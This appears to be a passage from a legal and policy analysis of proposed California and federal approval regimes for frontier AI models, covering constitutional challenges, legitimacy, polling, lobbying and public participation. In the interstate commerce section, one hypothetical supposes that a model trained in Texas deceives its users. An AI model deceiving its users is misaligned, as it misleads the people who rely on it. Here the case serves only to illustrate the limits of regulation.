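| Safeguard | Oldham's delay orders | Ramarao's approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Four specific findings | Broad grounds, including the public interest |
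| Prompt decision | 45 days, then automatic approval | 90 days, with no limit on extensions |
| Review by a court | Yes, expedited | Yes, but a refusal normally stays in force meanwhile |
| Government must justify a refusal | Yes | Yes, if the company has a certificate |

Oldham's delay orders would fare well in court, but his measure also let the commission require approval for high-risk expansions, with no standard or deadline. That power would need careful regulations to survive. Ramarao's procedure shares a flaw that the *Bernstein* panel criticised in the encryption rules. Officials there also had 90 days, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline.

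Oldham tried to avoid the dispute with a set of speech clauses. One declares that the expansion rules treat AI systems "as commercial products and services" and do not regulate what they express, though a judge would not have to accept that description. Another provides that nothing in the measure requires approval to publish anything the First Amendment protects. This makes the measure safer in court but could cancel one of its most important rules, because the commission would lose its power over open release if a judge decided that publishing weights is protected expression.

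The weakest part of the frontier measure is its category of harm to democracy, which includes "targeted persuasion" and manipulation of public discourse. If the commission delayed a model because it wrote unusually persuasive campaign messages, the delay would restrict political speech, which courts protect most strongly. Oldham's speech clauses narrow the category to deception and fake coordination around elections. He also made the five categories of harm independent, so a court could strike down this one and leave the rest.

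Compulsory disclosure raises a related problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit decided that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A public protection plan that explained a company's approach to "public discourse" might face the same objection.

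States can more easily require companies to disclose plain facts about a product. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and xAI sued to stop it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in March. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, but still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim after presenting more evidence. xAI appealed, and California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute describes its brief in the case, which argues that such laws give the public information that developers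 keep to themselves.

Other recent decisions give limited guidance. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to suspend California's limits on personalised feeds, which TikTok, Meta and YouTube had challenged on free speech grounds. That case concerned the design of social media, not the release of a model. In October, a different appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, issued a one-sentence order suspending Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people while xAI challenges it. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a district judge had refused to suspend the ban because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The appeals court gave no reasons for disagreeing, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*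 (2026) notes, so a law can be suspended long before any court explains what is wrong with it.

Restrictions on publishing research would be much harder to defend than requirements that products be approved. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. One justice's test, which later courts have used, requires "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge found such a danger and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. If the NSA had ordered OpenAI and Anthropic not to publish their findings on cryptography, instead of reportedly asking them to pause, it would probably have had to meet this standard.

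### Interstate commerce

A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule could affect customers in all 50 states. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

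In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold California's voter-approved ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small spaces. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce almost none, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. But six justices kept a balancing test, under which a law can still fail if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

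Oldham's frontier measure had a strong defense against the claim that it discriminated against out-of-state companies, because it applied only to companies with substantial research in California and so burdened local employers more than outsiders. Oldham also limited its reach. Companies could comply through safeguards that applied only to Californians, and the commission could not make approval depend on changes to a model's training unless the training took place in California on Californian infrastructure or used Californians' data illegally.

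This last limit would have greatly reduced the commission's control. Suppose researchers in San Francisco train a model in a Texas data centre, and tests show that it deceives its users. The commission could demand a warning or a filter for Californian users, but it could not require the company to train the deception out. Since developers do much of their training outside the state, the commission would often have had to accept measures that left the model itself unchanged.

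It could still have delayed the Texas training run. Training a large enough model counted as an expansion, and Oldham allowed orders about work elsewhere if the company used Californian staff. The company would object that California was stopping work in Texas on a model that might never be sold to Californians. It could cite a 2025 Eighth Circuit decision that blocked Minnesota from controlling generic drug prices in sales entirely outside the state. California would reply that it was regulating people at work in San Francisco. That reply is fair if staff there direct the run, but weak if they only advise on it.

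The relocation clause is more vulnerable. Oldham let the commission impose conditions when a company moved its main research or important AI assets out of California. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona tried to make a grower pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its existing plant 31 miles away in California. The Supreme Court struck down the order. The Court has been especially suspicious of laws that make a business do work in one state that it could do more efficiently in another. California could safely ask for notice of a move, but a condition that made moving expensive would probably fail.

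Ramarao's measure has a different territorial problem. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit, and the state where a company is incorporated normally governs its internal organisation. California can supervise charitable property within its borders, but a court might doubt that this power extends to deciding who sits on a Delaware board.

### Pre-emption

A state law with no other defect still fails if valid federal law overrides it. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through orders and lawsuits, and Congress has considered doing so by statute.

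In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department's 9 January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), cites the cost of complying with 50 different sets of rules. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains why neither the order nor the task force displaces any state law. Congress can override state law, as can an agency using power that Congress gave it. The task force can only ask a court to find a particular state law invalid.

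The administration's main test case concerned a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems. xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). That argument has little relevance to an approval rule based on hacking tests. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department did not mention the law's effects on other states, although the president's order had suggested that argument.

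The Commerce Department was also supposed to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March, a deadline that Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) was still discussing in late April. By July Colorado had repealed its law, though a new federal proposal, described in Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), still singled it out. The Justice Department also filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Despite this pressure, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that other states were regulating AI more.

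Congress is the bigger threat to a state commission. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December.

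Oldham tried to protect his measure by declaring that federal law would override it only if Congress said so expressly or if a company could not obey both laws. He had no power to set that limit, because federal law determines when it overrides other laws. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Honda could have fitted one without breaking any federal rule, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim because the federal government had deliberately let manufacturers choose among different safety systems. Another of Oldham's clauses contradicts the first and comes closer to this principle, because it says the measure gives way whenever it would "frustrate" federal requirements.

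Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer may release its model if government testers miss their deadline. If Congress adopted that proposal, a company could still obey a California order to delay release by waiting. But a court might decide that Congress wanted the release to go ahead, and that federal law therefore overrides California's order.

Part of a state measure could survive even a broad federal safety law. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but in *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court let California refuse permission for new nuclear plants because the state's reason was the cost of storing waste. If Congress took control of only the safety aspects of AI, California might still be able to act on job losses. It could not cite job losses to delay a model if its real concern was safety.

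### Property

The terms nexus and proportionality come from disputes over building permits. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but an agency could avoid paying by making owners give up property in exchange for a permit. The owners in *Nollan* (1987) wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The California Coastal Commission agreed only if they let the public walk along their beach, because the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court held that a permit condition needs an "essential nexus" with the harm, and struck this one down because a path along the beach does nothing for someone looking from the road.

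A permit condition must also match the size of the harm. In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city required a shopkeeper to give up part of her land for a cycle path before she could enlarge her shop. The city had shown that a larger shop would bring more traffic, but not that the path was roughly proportional to that increase. *Sheetz* (2024) extended this reasoning to general rules passed by legislators. A Californian had paid a $23,420 traffic fee to put a prefabricated house on his land, and state courts had rejected his claim because the fee came from legislation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, but did not decide whether the fee was too high.

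If a commission held back a model until its developer paid to help displaced workers, the developer could compare itself to these owners. An initiative is a form of legislation, so after *Sheetz* voters' approval would not have exempted Oldham's measure from the test. He therefore wrote the test into the measure and required written findings on both points.

The Constitution probably did not require him to. The Supreme Court has applied the test to land, not to ordinary business permits. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it let the government use a pesticide maker's secret test data as a condition of permission to sell, provided the company knew the terms when it applied. In *Horne* (2015), however, it refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege that growers had to give up part of their crop to receive. *Monsanto* is the closer precedent for a model that can find new ways into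 computer networks, and *Horne* for a chatbot that corrects essays. Oldham's caution would have protected the measure if courts extended the test, but otherwise it let companies challenge payments that the Constitution would not let them challenge.

Two cases about displaced tenants show how a court might treat payments to displaced workers. In 2014 a federal judge struck down a San Francisco rule that made some landlords pay departing tenants the difference between their old rent and the market rent for two years, because the landlords had not caused the city's high rents. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld smaller relocation payments in Oakland as normal regulation of landlords. Developers would cite the San Francisco case and add that, unlike landlords, they usually have no relationship with the people who are displaced. Oldham's demand for proof of each company's contribution is a good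 legal answer to this argument, though that proof would be hard to find.

Two other property claims look weak. A 180-day delay probably would not count as a taking of the model, because the Supreme Court decided in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. Developers could also claim that disclosure destroys their trade secrets. xAI made this claim against AB 2013, but Judge Bernal found that the company had described datasets in general without identifying what was special about its own. Oldham's measure allowed companies to keep trade secrets out of public documents and made it a crime for staff to leak them.

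Ramarao's charitable asset fee is more vulnerable to a court challenge. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and a fee equal to the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets could be out of proportion to a single broken promise. Her best defence would be that the state was returning charitable property to its original purpose, not punishing anyone.

### Vague standards and emergency orders

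The right to due process includes fair notice of what the law requires. Judges insist on this most strongly when a violation can lead to prison. Ramarao's phrases "public interest" and "transformative technology" are therefore risky in a measure with criminal penalties. Oldham limited prison to deliberate acts that are easier to recognise, such as lying to the commission or defying certain emergency orders.

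Judges do not expect a statute to define every word. xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset", but Judge Bernal noted that the company had used the word comfortably throughout its own complaint. A numerical trigger such as 10²⁶ operations would usually be clear enough for a court, even if it is a poor measure of danger.

Due process also normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government shuts down part of its business, except in emergencies. In *Hodel* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a coal mine immediately if it endangered the public, because the operator could get a quick hearing afterwards. Oldham's emergency orders, with a court hearing within 72 hours, fit this pattern well, as does Ramarao's ten-day limit, which only a court can extend.

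Mark and Scher consider due process a minor problem for approval rules, but they advise legislators to specify when a developer acquires a right to develop or release a model. A company that has never had permission has a weaker due process claim than one whose certificate the board wants to revoke. Oldham required notice and a chance to be heard before revocation, except in emergencies.

### Federal boards

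A federal board would avoid the problems of interstate commerce and pre-emption, but it could no longer have the traditional independence from the president. A 1935 case, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to create agencies whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason. The Supreme Court overturned it by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the president had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service was inconsistent with his priorities, and that the court found this lawful. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* gives a similar account. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme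 Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026).

A future AI board would probably not qualify for the same exception, so a president could dismiss members for delaying a friend's model or approving a critic's. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring published reasons, fixed deadlines and quick access to a court, but none of these would prevent a dismissal. The ruling concerns the federal executive, so California could still protect its own commissioners.

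Moving power to a private body would not solve the problem. FINRA answers to the SEC, whose members the president can presumably now remove. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot use that much government power alone. An AI authority that could shut a developer out of the market would need similar supervision.

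Federal agencies also have less freedom than they once did to interpret their own powers. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance. Whether to require approval for frontier AI would almost certainly be such a question.

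If Congress told an agency only to "ensure the safe deployment of AI", the agency might therefore be unable to stop a training run, restrict internal use or forbid the publication of weights. Congress would have to name those powers. It could still leave technical details to experts, since *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give an agency discretion explicitly, such as by telling it to define "frontier model" and update the definition every year. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has general authority over what AI models can do. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic tested that conclusion, but the restrictions ended before a court could settle the matter.

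Writing the rules would also take time. Mark and Scher write that White House review of an important draft can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more. These steps can total 240 days, not counting drafting, and complex rules can need a longer comment period. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task that leading models can handle would more than quadruple in 240 days. Congress could exempt an AI agency from White House review, and agencies can skip public comment for "good cause". Courts accepted that justification for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates for security reasons.

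A federal AI board might also have to sue in court instead of imposing fines itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that a company or person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties. This right does not bind the states, so Oldham's commission would not have had the same difficulty.

### The most serious challenges for each design

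This section ranks legal challenges by how likely they are to succeed and how much of the rule a court would strike down if they did. For instance, a lawsuit against protecting federal board members from being fired would almost certainly succeed, but the board could keep working under the president's control. The rankings are judgements because no court has yet ruled on an approval system for frontier AI.

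| Design | Most serious | Next | Least serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldham's frontier measure | Pre-emption, if Congress passes a broad law | Free speech, mainly against the democracy category and high-risk approvals | Due process in emergencies |
| Ramarao's measure | Free speech, because of broad grounds and unlimited waiting | Excessive fines, against the charitable asset fee | Due process in emergencies |
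| Federal approval under a new law | Free speech | Officials exceeding the powers Congress named | Property |
| Federal approval without a new law | No clear authority from Congress | Free speech | Property |
| Federal testing with no power to block | Free speech, against compulsory publication of findings | Officials exceeding the powers Congress named | Property |

Challenges based on interstate commerce would threaten particular orders under Oldham's measure more than the measure as a whole. California's constitution also limits an initiative to one subject. The measure covers both elections and unemployment, but Oldham described the five harms it addresses as "distinct manifestations of a single phenomenon", and the state's courts usually accept a reasonable connection of this kind.

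Oldham asked judges to repair any invalid provisions of the frontier measure where possible, and listed the core provisions he most wanted to keep. The list includes registration, the commission, safety risks, penalties and the commission's general power to "approve, condition, or delay" expansions. It omits the section that sets out certification, notice and delay. A court that followed his priorities literally could therefore leave the commission with its power to delay a model but without the findings and deadlines that made the power easiest to defend.

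## Who has the right to decide

A court can decide whether a board's power over AI developers is lawful, but people who call a board illegitimate often have a different complaint. They may mean that no fair process gave the board its authority, that nobody can challenge its decisions, or that its members aren't competent to make them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew part of this distinction in *Governing in Europe* (1999) by separating government by the people from government for the people. The philosopher Philip Pettit made the power to contest decisions central to his account of democracy in *Republicanism* (1997).

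A body can have one of these qualities and lack the others:

| | Authority from a fair public process | Outsiders can challenge decisions | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commerce secretary, restricting Fable 5 | Yes, through an elected president and the Senate | Only on narrow grounds | Disputed |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Yes, but only to test and advise | Little to challenge | Strong on hacking |
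| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | No | Trustees chosen for expertise |
| Oldham's commission, if voters had passed it | Yes | Mostly companies | Unknown |

Strength on one criterion does not make up for weakness on another. If a governor appointed friends to a board and the courts heard every appeal, the board would have authority and its decisions could be challenged, but its members still might not understand the evidence about a model.

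The right to challenge a decision can also be unequal. Oldham let "any person subject to this Act" contest the commission's definition of a highly capable system. A company could have used this procedure to argue that the definition was too strict, but a resident who thought it too lax would have had to rely on general administrative law.

### The case for public control

Company executives currently make most of the decisions that an approval board would take over. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) uses as its main example a remark by Sam Altman that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Every country makes similar trade-offs, such as accepting some road deaths in exchange for travel, but legislators rather than carmakers set the speed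 limits. Some of the people harmed by AI may never have used the model or bought anything from its developer, such as patients whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack.

Austin is just as critical of federal officials. President Trump threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. The morning after several of them signed the White House accord, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed that his agency was investigating some of the signatories. Days later, Trump appointed the chairman to the task force that manages government relations with the same companies. Austin infers that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and threaten antitrust action against the rest. These officials have authority from an election, but they decide in private, and the public has no way to contest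 their decisions.

This is a strong argument against leaving the choice to executives, but a weaker one for a board in particular, because Congress could set limits itself and let the courts enforce them.

### What the polls asked

Austin also relies on public opinion, citing a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. As Austin describes it, the second question combines two issues, so people worried about superintelligence and people worried about their electricity bills could both have said yes.

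Poll answers about data centre construction alone vary with how the question is worded. A poll by a firm that advises AI laboratories found that 49% supported a moratorium on new data centres, 16% opposed one and 27% chose neither (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026). *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports 65% support for a pause lasting until the government has written AI rules. Support also weakens when companies promise to cover the electricity costs, according to *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

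Most polls find that people want more regulation, though by very different margins. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a University of Southern California survey, found that 76% think the government does too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* put the figure at 65% earlier in the year, and a June poll by The Center Square, a news service, put it at only 45%. Even in the June poll, respondents chose "too little" over "too much" by more than three to one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in opinions about the speed of AI development.

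Two polls covered policies closer to pre-approval. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters chose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards won every time. Forced choices show which option people prefer, but not how much they care. The same survey found majority support in every political group for a "formal review process" for AI models, the Star-Telegram reported. In a Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test systems for safety before release. But people who want experts to test a model may still want the company to decide whether to release it.

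| Poll | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | 2,980 Americans, October 2026 | Government regulation of AI | 76% too little |
| The Center Square | 2,585 respondents, June 2026 | Government regulation of AI | 45% too little, 23% about right, 13% too much |
| Labow | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Formal review of models | Support from 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans, 63% of independents |
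| Whittaker | 1,000 registered voters, July 2026 | Safety standards for the most powerful models | 84% support |

Other results point in the opposite direction. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned by a group founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The voters agreed that the public should decide AI's future, but ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Whittaker found that voters worried much more about scams and online predators than about the pace of AI, and preferred managing the technology to stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society, yet 50% called it good for them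 personally.

The biggest difficulty for advocates of a board is that people disagree about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Gallup found nearly equal support for rules written by the government (54%) and rules that companies write together (53%). Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. In the University of Southern California survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 59% did not trust the national government at all to do so.

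Many people have also never heard the arguments against regulation. A 2025 University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults tried to correct for this by briefing respondents first. The briefing included, for instance, the claim that some experts consider the long-term dangers exaggerated (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). Respondents found the argument about harm to innovation persuasive, yet majorities in both parties still backed five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. This is better evidence of considered opinion than a quick poll, but it doesn't show whether people would want a board to make the final decision on a release either.

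### The case against a board

Unelected commissioners may be no more accountable than executives. Oldham's commissioners would have served six-year terms, and nobody could have dismissed them for an unpopular decision. Voters could have replaced the governor, but the governor's appointees would have stayed. Protection from dismissal makes it harder for companies to influence a board through the governor, but it limits the public's influence in the same way, so any board independent enough to resist the industry can also resist voters. Published reasons and appeals to a court reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

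Another objection to a state board is that one state would decide for everyone. About 10.9 million Californians voted for governor in 2022. With a similar turnout, about 5.5 million people, or 1.6% of the US population, could have passed a law that delayed products used around the world. Defenders can reply that a handful of executives in the same state already make these decisions without any vote. Oldham limited the commission's reach outside California, which makes the measure fairer to outsiders but less useful against dangers that cross borders.

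Critics also argue that requiring approval protects the largest companies, because they can most easily afford it. Oldham's fees are only weak evidence for this. A company with $20 million in California revenue would have paid $250,000 to register, or 1.25% of that revenue, a much larger share than the leading developers would have paid. But the law applied only to companies that were large by some other measure, so such a company could probably have afforded the fee.

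The certification rules would have given certified companies a 31-day advantage over uncertified ones each time, because their notice period was shorter. The commission could also have delayed a newcomer specifically to stop it from overtaking certified competitors. A leading developer might therefore have adopted an expensive safeguard partly because its rivals would struggle to match it. Oldham required best practices to be feasible for companies of comparable scale. It also listed concentration of power among the harms to prevent, so the commission would have had to fight concentration while enforcing a rule that favoured the leaders.

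### Developers' principles and political spending

Developers agree in principle that the public should decide. OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 blueprint that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules", and that no single laboratory should set the pace of innovation. It also asked Congress in the blueprint to leave each release decision to the developer and to override state laws on frontier safety once a federal framework exists. An elected Congress could choose this arrangement, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But the public would then control the testing and disclosure rules while companies still decided what to release.

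OpenAI has also tried to influence the rules it says governments should make. Documents that Time published in 2023 show that the company lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. Its spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

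Much larger sums go into elections. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise unlimited money, started with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money rather than the company's. Bores became one of the industry's main targets when he ran for Congress, and he lost. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

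Lobbying and donations are legal, and Bores might have lost anyway. The industry also loses sometimes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes the moratorium as a potential win for AI companies. Still, a developer is not neutral if it defers to elected governments while its leaders help choose who is elected. A fairer test of OpenAI's principle is whether the company accepts rules it did not want. Its blueprint partly passes, because it treats the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a foundation for federal law.

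### Writing the law by ballot

A ballot initiative gives the public the most direct authority, and California has used the method since 1911. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, count 2,152 initiatives submitted for an official title, of which 19% reached the ballot. Voters passed 35% of those, so only about one proposal in 15 became law.

Californians like making laws by ballot initiative, according to Klaus and colleagues, but complain that initiatives are too complicated, that special interests have too much influence and that they lack the information to choose well. When in doubt, they tend to vote no. Oldham's frontier AI measure was 28 pages long, and its definitions depended on computing operations and benchmark scores. The Attorney General of California had to summarize it in no more than 100 words and named only three of its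 five harms. Most voters would have had to rely on that summary, the campaigns and endorsements from people they trusted.

Voters also could not have changed the initiative's wording. State law gives the public 30 days to comment on a new initiative and the proponent five more days to amend it. Oldham submitted his amendments on 5 January 2026, the last possible day. If a campaign collects a quarter of the signatures it needs, legislators must hold a hearing, but they cannot edit the text. A legislative committee might have noticed that leading models could no longer meet Oldham's benchmark trigger, but voters could only have accepted the mistake or rejected the whole measure.

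The legislature normally cannot amend an initiative after it passes without another public vote. Oldham would have let two-thirds of each house, meaning 54 Assembly members and 27 senators, amend the law to further its purposes. Any change that narrowed its coverage, weakened enforcement, reduced the commission's authority or limited companies' duties to address harm would still have needed voters' approval. For example, legislators could have extended the 45-day notice period to 60 days themselves, but shortening it to 30 would probably have required a public vote.

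This one-way rule would have guarded against the lobbying that often weakens bills. But a law can also prove too strict, and a correction might have had to wait up to two years. The commission could have softened some rules without voter approval, since it set the capability thresholds by regulation, but it could not have changed the deadlines. A better clause would let a large majority of legislators strengthen or weaken the law after a public hearing and with published reasons.

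California has already created a technology regulator by initiative. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures for a privacy measure, then withdrew it when legislators passed a privacy law instead. In 2020 he sponsored Proposition 24, which passed with 56% of the vote. It strengthened that law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The threat of an initiative can therefore be useful even without a vote, but it is credible only if the sponsor has enough money to reach the ballot.

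Companies, including AI developers, can also use California's ballot initiative process, which Californians adopted to get around powerful railway companies. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent roughly $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them treat drivers as contractors. Legislators need a seven-eighths vote to amend it. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to combine their competing ballot measures on chatbots and children.

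### Laws aimed at one company

ArcaMax described Ramarao's measure only as an attempt to reverse OpenAI's conversion. The final text no longer allowed a reversal and never names OpenAI, but the company remained the obvious target. Voters in such a campaign may judge a company's reputation more than the proposed rule.

Singling out one company is fair if the reason for the rule applies only to that company. OpenAI accepted charitable assets and made promises about them, while Anthropic and Google did not, so a law enforcing those promises can reasonably apply only to OpenAI. But the risk that a model will help hackers doesn't depend on the developer's legal history. Ramarao therefore has a good reason to limit her rules on charitable assets to OpenAI, but not to limit her safety reviews in the same way.

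Under California's constitution, an initiative also cannot take effect if it "names or identifies any private corporation" to perform a function or to have a power or duty. In 1989 the state's Supreme Court used this clause to strike down part of an insurance initiative that would have set up a consumer advocacy corporation. OpenAI could have argued that a definition written around its history identifies it as clearly as its name would, though Ramarao could have replied that her definition might also cover some universities.

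### Workers, assemblies and hearings

A law could give affected people a direct part in decisions instead of leaving them to experts. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) calls for organising and funding worker and community groups so that they can take part where key decisions are made. Oldham's measure, despite its title, reserved no seat for workers. It created an advisory committee on the economy and the workforce, but filled it with experts and let the commission ignore their advice.

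German companies provide some of the best evidence on worker seats. A 1994 reform exempted new, smaller stock corporations from giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while older ones had to keep them. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and after the change. Worker seats did not raise wages, but companies that had them invested more in buildings and equipment. A minority of seats can therefore affect decisions, though not always in the way supporters expect.

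Workers inside an AI laboratory may also want different things from workers outside it. Democratic Intelligence, which promotes workplace democracy, coordinated a conference at the British parliament on 20 November 2026 about giving laboratory staff a voice in governance. Staff know about dangers early and can refuse to build something. But many own shares in their employer, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees used their collective power to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed. A translator who loses work to AI has no vote inside the laboratory, so a public board would need separate representatives for displaced workers.

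A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Its effect depends heavily on what happens to those recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 voters repealed the ban by 66% to 34%. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals after President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass them on "without filter". The government then weakened or dropped many of them, and the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

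AI companies have consulted the public on a smaller scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. The following year, Anthropic itself chose one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the rules for its Claude models.

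An assembly could advise the board once a year on questions of value that experts have no special right to settle, such as how much risk of a serious cyberattack is acceptable in exchange for earlier medical research. The board would apply the answer and have to explain publicly any decision to depart from it. An assembly would be poorly suited to reviewing individual models, because that takes technical skill and must finish within weeks.

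Public hearings are easier to arrange but often favour organised interests. Oldham required them for the governor's three nominees, and the commission would have had to take public comments on its regulations. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied comments on 40 US federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in response to other commenters.

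California has a partial remedy in how it regulates electricity and gas companies. A publicly funded office argues for customers before the state's utilities commission, and the commission can make companies reimburse outside groups that contribute substantially to a decision. Oldham let successful plaintiffs recover their legal fees in court but offered nothing similar to participants in the commission's own proceedings, to which developers could have sent teams of lawyers and engineers.
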